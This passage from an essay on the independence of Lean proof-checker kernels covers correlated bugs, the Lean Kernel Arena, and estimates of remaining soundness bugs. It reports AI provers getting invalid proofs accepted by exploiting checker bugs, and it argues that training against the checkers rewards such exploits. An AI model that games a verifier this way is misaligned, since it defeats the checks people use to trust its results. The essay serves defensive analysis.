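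Coincidence might explain the timing but not the contents of the file. The old nanoda accepted the term in the unchecked position, so the person or model that built the proof probably either knew about nanoda's bug or tried terms until one passed. The bug report is an obvious source of this knowledge, but a strong model could also have found the bug by reading nanoda's code, as Chen may have done. A log of what the model read while it worked would help decide between these explanations.

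If the model relied on the report, people who check untrusted proofs were most at risk between the report's publication and the day they updated their checkers. If the model found the bug itself, they are at risk even with up-to-date checkers, because unreported bugs in those checkers are just as easy to find. The August exploit of the test for propositions fits the second possibility, because OpenAI's models found a way past the official kernel that also worked on nanoda. But it does not show whether Kumar's model relied on the report in July.

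### What independence would be worth

Suppose that two checkers each wrongly accept one invalid proof in 1,000. If their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that both accept a given invalid proof is

1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000

Now suppose that they have a tenth of their mistakes in common, perhaps because both authors followed the same line of the official code. The chance that an invalid proof hits one of these common mistakes is

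1/10 × 1/1,000 = 1/10,000

The remaining mistakes add less than one in a million to this, so the two checkers fail together about a hundred times as often as they would if their failures were independent. Adding a third checker with the same shared mistakes would leave the rate at one in 10,000, and so would removing every other mistake from all the checkers. Most of the benefit of a second checker therefore depends on the mistakes it shares with the first, which comparing the two programs cannot reveal.

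Neither figure describes a prover that searches for failures. Both treat an invalid proof as a random draw, whereas a prover in training can make millions of attempts and repeat whatever works. Even at one in a million, a prover that made ten million unrelated invalid attempts would expect ten joint acceptances. The chance of getting none would be

e^(−10) ≈ 1/22,000

After one success, training would make the same trick more frequent. An attacker who reads the source code does not need luck. Carneiro, for example, constructed his overflow exploit from a failed proof, although random proofs would almost never have triggered the overflow. Such an attacker's success depends on whether a joint failure exists and how much work it takes to find.

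How developers use the second checker therefore matters. If they reward a model only when both checkers accept, training pushes the model towards invalid proofs that both accept. If they train against one kernel and run the other only on finished proofs, the model gets no feedback about the second kernel's bugs. The second verdict is then stronger evidence, although the model may still know about those bugs from public code and reports.

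### Knight and Leveson's experiment

John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Engineers at the time hoped to make critical software more reliable by having separate teams write several versions and taking a vote among their outputs. They based this hope on the first calculation above.

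Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs from the same specification. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. After each had passed 200 random acceptance tests, Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on one million random inputs and compared the answers with those of a reference program.

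Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst failed on less than 1% of the inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, when their individual failure rates would lead us to expect only about 130 if their failures had been independent. On a few inputs, eight programs failed together.

Some of the students had made the same mistake without copying from each other, for example by comparing the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons always agree in exact arithmetic, but they sometimes differ at the limited precision that the task required. Several people can easily find the same shortcut attractive and overlook the same exception, and shortcuts in proof checkers carry a similar risk.

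In the published counts, when one program failed, another chosen at random failed on the same input about 2% of the time. If failures had been independent, the figure would have been less than 0.1%. Running two programs instead of one therefore made undetected failures much rarer, but not nearly as rare as multiplying their failure rates would predict.

The 2% figure does not transfer directly to proof checkers. The students worked from a common specification. Lean has no complete specification, so developers of Lean checkers often consult the official kernel, which makes shared mistakes more likely. But they also exchange tests and repair their programs, which removes some of those mistakes. Knight and Leveson used random inputs, so their measured rate is weak evidence of how often someone looking for joint failures would find them.

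### Six entries that accept the same invalid file

The Lean Kernel Arena allows a roughly similar comparison of proof checkers. In the copy of 28 November 2026, six of the 36 entries accept an invalid test called `rec-rule-proof-irrel-nested`, 28 reject it, and two decline. The test's name suggests that it contains a false recursor rule for a nested type, which a checker can miss because Lean treats all proofs of the same proposition as equal. A simpler test, `rec-rule-proof-irrel`, appears to contain the same fault without the nesting.

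| Entry | Language | Verdict on the simpler test | Invalid files accepted in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| nanoclo | Rust | accepts | 2 |
| nanoclo-fortran | Fortran | accepts | 6 |
| lazylean | C++ | accepts | 3 |
| vow-lean-kernel | Vow | rejects | 2 |
| metalean-slow | Lean | rejects | 4 |
| metalean-fast | Lean | rejects | 5 |

Some of these six failures are related. Lean Kernel Arena lists the same source version, cc8ccb6, for both metalean entries, so they are two configurations of one program. The two nanoclo entries are written in different languages, but their names suggest that one is a translation of the other.

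The Arena's 30 tests without an expected answer are another way to trace such relationships. Developers have no official answer to aim for, so a checker's verdicts on these tests reflect choices in its design. For example, Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "nanobruijn"* describes nanobruijn as a fork of nanoda's code in which Claude wrote all the changes. Nanobruijn and nanoda give the same verdict on 28 of the tests, and both run out of time on the other two. Nanoda and the official kernel, which have separate code, give opposite verdicts on five of those 28.

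By this measure the nanoclo entries are closely related, since any two of them agree on every one of these tests where both give a verdict. The programs nanoclo, lazylean, metalean and the Vow checker look much less alike, as any two of them give opposite verdicts on at least six tests. The six acceptances therefore probably come from four programs, and the verdicts show no sign that the four share code. But matching verdicts are only indirect evidence, and someone would have to compare the source code to be sure.

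Other files show the same clustering. If the metalean entries count as one program and the nanoclo entries as another, seven programs accept at least one invalid file. Together they accept 14 of the 97 files, and seven of those 14 are accepted by more than one program. If each program's mistakes were spread randomly over the 97 files, we would expect about two cases of a pair of programs accepting the same file. There are 12, six of them on `rec-rule-proof-irrel-nested`.

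This excess does not prove that the authors copied from one another, because independently written programs can fail on the same hard cases. Many of the 97 files contain simple errors that almost every checker catches, so the checkers' remaining mistakes fall on a few difficult files. The mistakes that several of the seven programs share mostly concern recursors and nested types, where the official kernel has also had bugs.

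The comparison also leaves out the strongest checkers, the 27 entries that accept none of the invalid files. If these 27 still share any mistakes, nobody has written a test for them.

### What March's zero was worth

In March, Stérin's search found no proof of False in Lean's official kernel. By mid-September, people had found five, four of them through bugs in the kernel. At least one of these bugs, Hulin's, was probably already there in March.

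A search can come back empty because there is little to find or because it is bad at finding what is there. Suppose that all four kernel bugs already existed in March, which is likely but not established, and that the search had the same independent chance of finding each. If that chance was one half, the probability of missing all four was

(1/2)⁴ = 1/16

or about 6%. If it was one in ten, the probability was

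(9/10)⁴ ≈ 0.66

The March search's failure to find a Lean bug is therefore much easier to explain if the search had only a small chance of finding any particular one. The seven proofs of False in Rocq do not contradict this, because the Rocq search had more precise tips and targeted a different kernel.

The same reasoning shows how far a clean result should change somebody's mind beforehand. Take a person who thinks it 90% likely that a kernel contains a soundness bug, and who gives a search an even chance of finding one if so. After an unsuccessful search, the probability of a bug is

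(0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1) ≈ 0.82

Suppose there is a 90% probability that a kernel contains a bug, and a search has a 50% chance of finding a bug if there is one. If the search finds nothing, the probability of a bug falls only to about 82%. If the search had a 95% chance of success, the probability would fall to about 31%. Without an estimate of this chance, readers can't work out how confident to be in the kernel after an unsuccessful search, however many hours of compute the search used.

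Developers could now partly measure how much an unsuccessful search shows for Lean. They could give Opus 4.6 the kernel as it stood in March, with the same tips and amount of compute as in the March run, and count how many of the summer's bugs it finds over several runs. The model came out before anyone published those bugs, so it could not know about them if it ran without internet access. This test would show whether the March run was unlucky or the method was weak. It would still provide little evidence about kinds of bugs that nobody has found yet.

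Better models are one possible reason for the summer's results, but more people were also looking, and each published fix showed them code worth searching. Nobody has separated these causes, so the rise from zero to five does not measure how much the models improved.

### Estimating how many bugs remain

Ecologists use a method called capture-recapture to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then make a second catch and count the marked fish. Software engineers have applied the same idea to bugs, with two searches in place of the two catches. The estimate of the total is

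total = (finds of search one × finds of search two) / common finds

If one search finds ten bugs, another finds eight, and four are the same, the second search has found 40% of the bugs known from the first. If it also found 40% of all the bugs, the estimated total is 10 × 8 / 4 = 20. The two searches have found 14 different bugs, so about six remain.

For Lean's official kernel the formula gives nothing useful. With zero finds in March, five in the summer and none in common, it becomes 0 × 5 / 0, which has no value. A standard correction for small samples adds one to each count and subtracts one from the result:

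(0 + 1) × (5 + 1) / (0 + 1) − 1 = 5

This number comes entirely from the second search, so it would be a mistake to take it literally and conclude that the kernel and runtime had contained only the five bugs already found.

Comparing the summer's searches with each other is not a sound way to estimate the number of bugs either. Hulin and Kumar each found one bug and Selsam found three, with none in common. Ecologists estimate the size of a population from the overlap between catches, where less overlap suggests a larger population, but this method assumes that the population stays the same. Lean's developers had fixed Hulin's and Kumar's bugs before they fixed Selsam's, so anyone searching the repaired kernel could not have found those two again. New features also add bugs between searches.

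The estimate also assumes that every bug is equally easy to find. Suppose that a kernel contains 10 obvious bugs, which every search finds, and 90 obscure ones, which no search finds. Two searches then find the same 10 bugs, so the estimate is 10 × 10 / 10 = 10, which leaves out the other 90. Real kernel bugs do differ widely in how hard they are to find. Hulin's bug came from a missing check, while the exploit of the equality cache was elaborate.

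The searches would have to be independent as well. People who hunt for kernel bugs read the same lists of old bugs and often use related models, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. If they avoid places others have searched, the overlap shrinks and the estimate becomes too high. The number of finds also depends on whether one counts faults, exploits or fixes. One change to Rocq fixed two of Stérin's bugs, and an OpenAI agent built two exploits from one bug in Lean.

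In a better trial, two teams would search the same frozen version of a kernel without contact, and neither would report any bugs until both had finished. Because some bugs are harder to find than others, the resulting estimate of the number of bugs would probably still be closer to a minimum than to the true total. Developers could also reasonably refuse to leave known soundness bugs unfixed for the weeks this would take.

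### What makes a joint failure less likely

More checkers help only if they fail on different proofs. In February, Breitner (2026) considered only three of the checkers in the Lean Kernel Arena complete. The Arena had 36 entries in November, but many are variants of each other, so they add less protection than 36 independent checkers would. Running nanobruijn after nanoda would add less than running kiota, which the Arena describes as "not a nanoda fork".

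Language models have made new kernels easier to write, but they may also be a new source of shared mistakes. Lean Kernel Arena reports that an agent wrote the entire Vow checker with Claude Code. Kernels written with the same model may share its mistakes even when they have no code in common. Nobody appears to have measured this. Until someone does, two kernels written by the same model in different languages should count as less independent than the difference in language suggests.

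When a user requires every checker to accept a proof, adding a weak checker cannot let more false theorems through, but it may reject valid proofs or fail to finish checking them. The Arena has a valid 1.5 GB test called `navier-stokes-euler`, which the official kernel and nanoda accept, Lean4Lean rejects and kiota declines. A user who required all four to accept it would have to investigate by hand, and would be tempted to ignore the next disagreement.

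Keeping checkers up to date takes less work, and up-to-date checkers would have rejected the Collatz file. Export files of important proofs are worth keeping and rechecking after updates, since a repaired kernel may reject something that an older one accepted. Fast automatic updates carry a risk, because an attacker who tampered with a checker's distribution would not need a kernel bug. Users who depend on several checkers therefore have reason to obtain them from separate sources.

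Developers add regression tests after fixing a bug to make sure that it does not return, and other checkers can then be tested for the same bug. An older copy of the Arena had 49 invalid files, about half the present number. Thirty-one entries now reject `nested-unused-param`, the test based on the Collatz bug, while four give no verdict and one, metalean-fast, accepts it. But the protection these tests give can be narrow. The Vow checker and both metalean entries reject `rec-rule-proof-irrel` but accept its nested version.

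A checker can also pass a regression test for the wrong reason. The older results in Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "sonanoda"* include a file called `large-elim-param`, based on a proof of False that Anthony Wang found with the AI system Aristotle. Sonanoda, another fork of nanoda, is credited with rejecting the file. But its error message shows that it stopped before checking any of the proof, because the first line lacked a field called `lean`. It might have accepted the file if that field had been present. Test authors can guard against this by pairing each invalid file with a valid one that is identical except for the error, and requiring the checker to accept the valid one.

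Of these remedies, only verification deals directly with mistakes that every author would make, because it compares a program with the typing rules rather than with another program. Carneiro reports progress on verifying Lean4Lean, but the unfinished part includes inductive types, where Lean4Lean inherited the Collatz bug. A completed proof would have to account for every argument that the kernel skipped, so it should expose a bug of that kind. It could still miss an error in the typing rules or in the runtime that executes the verified code.
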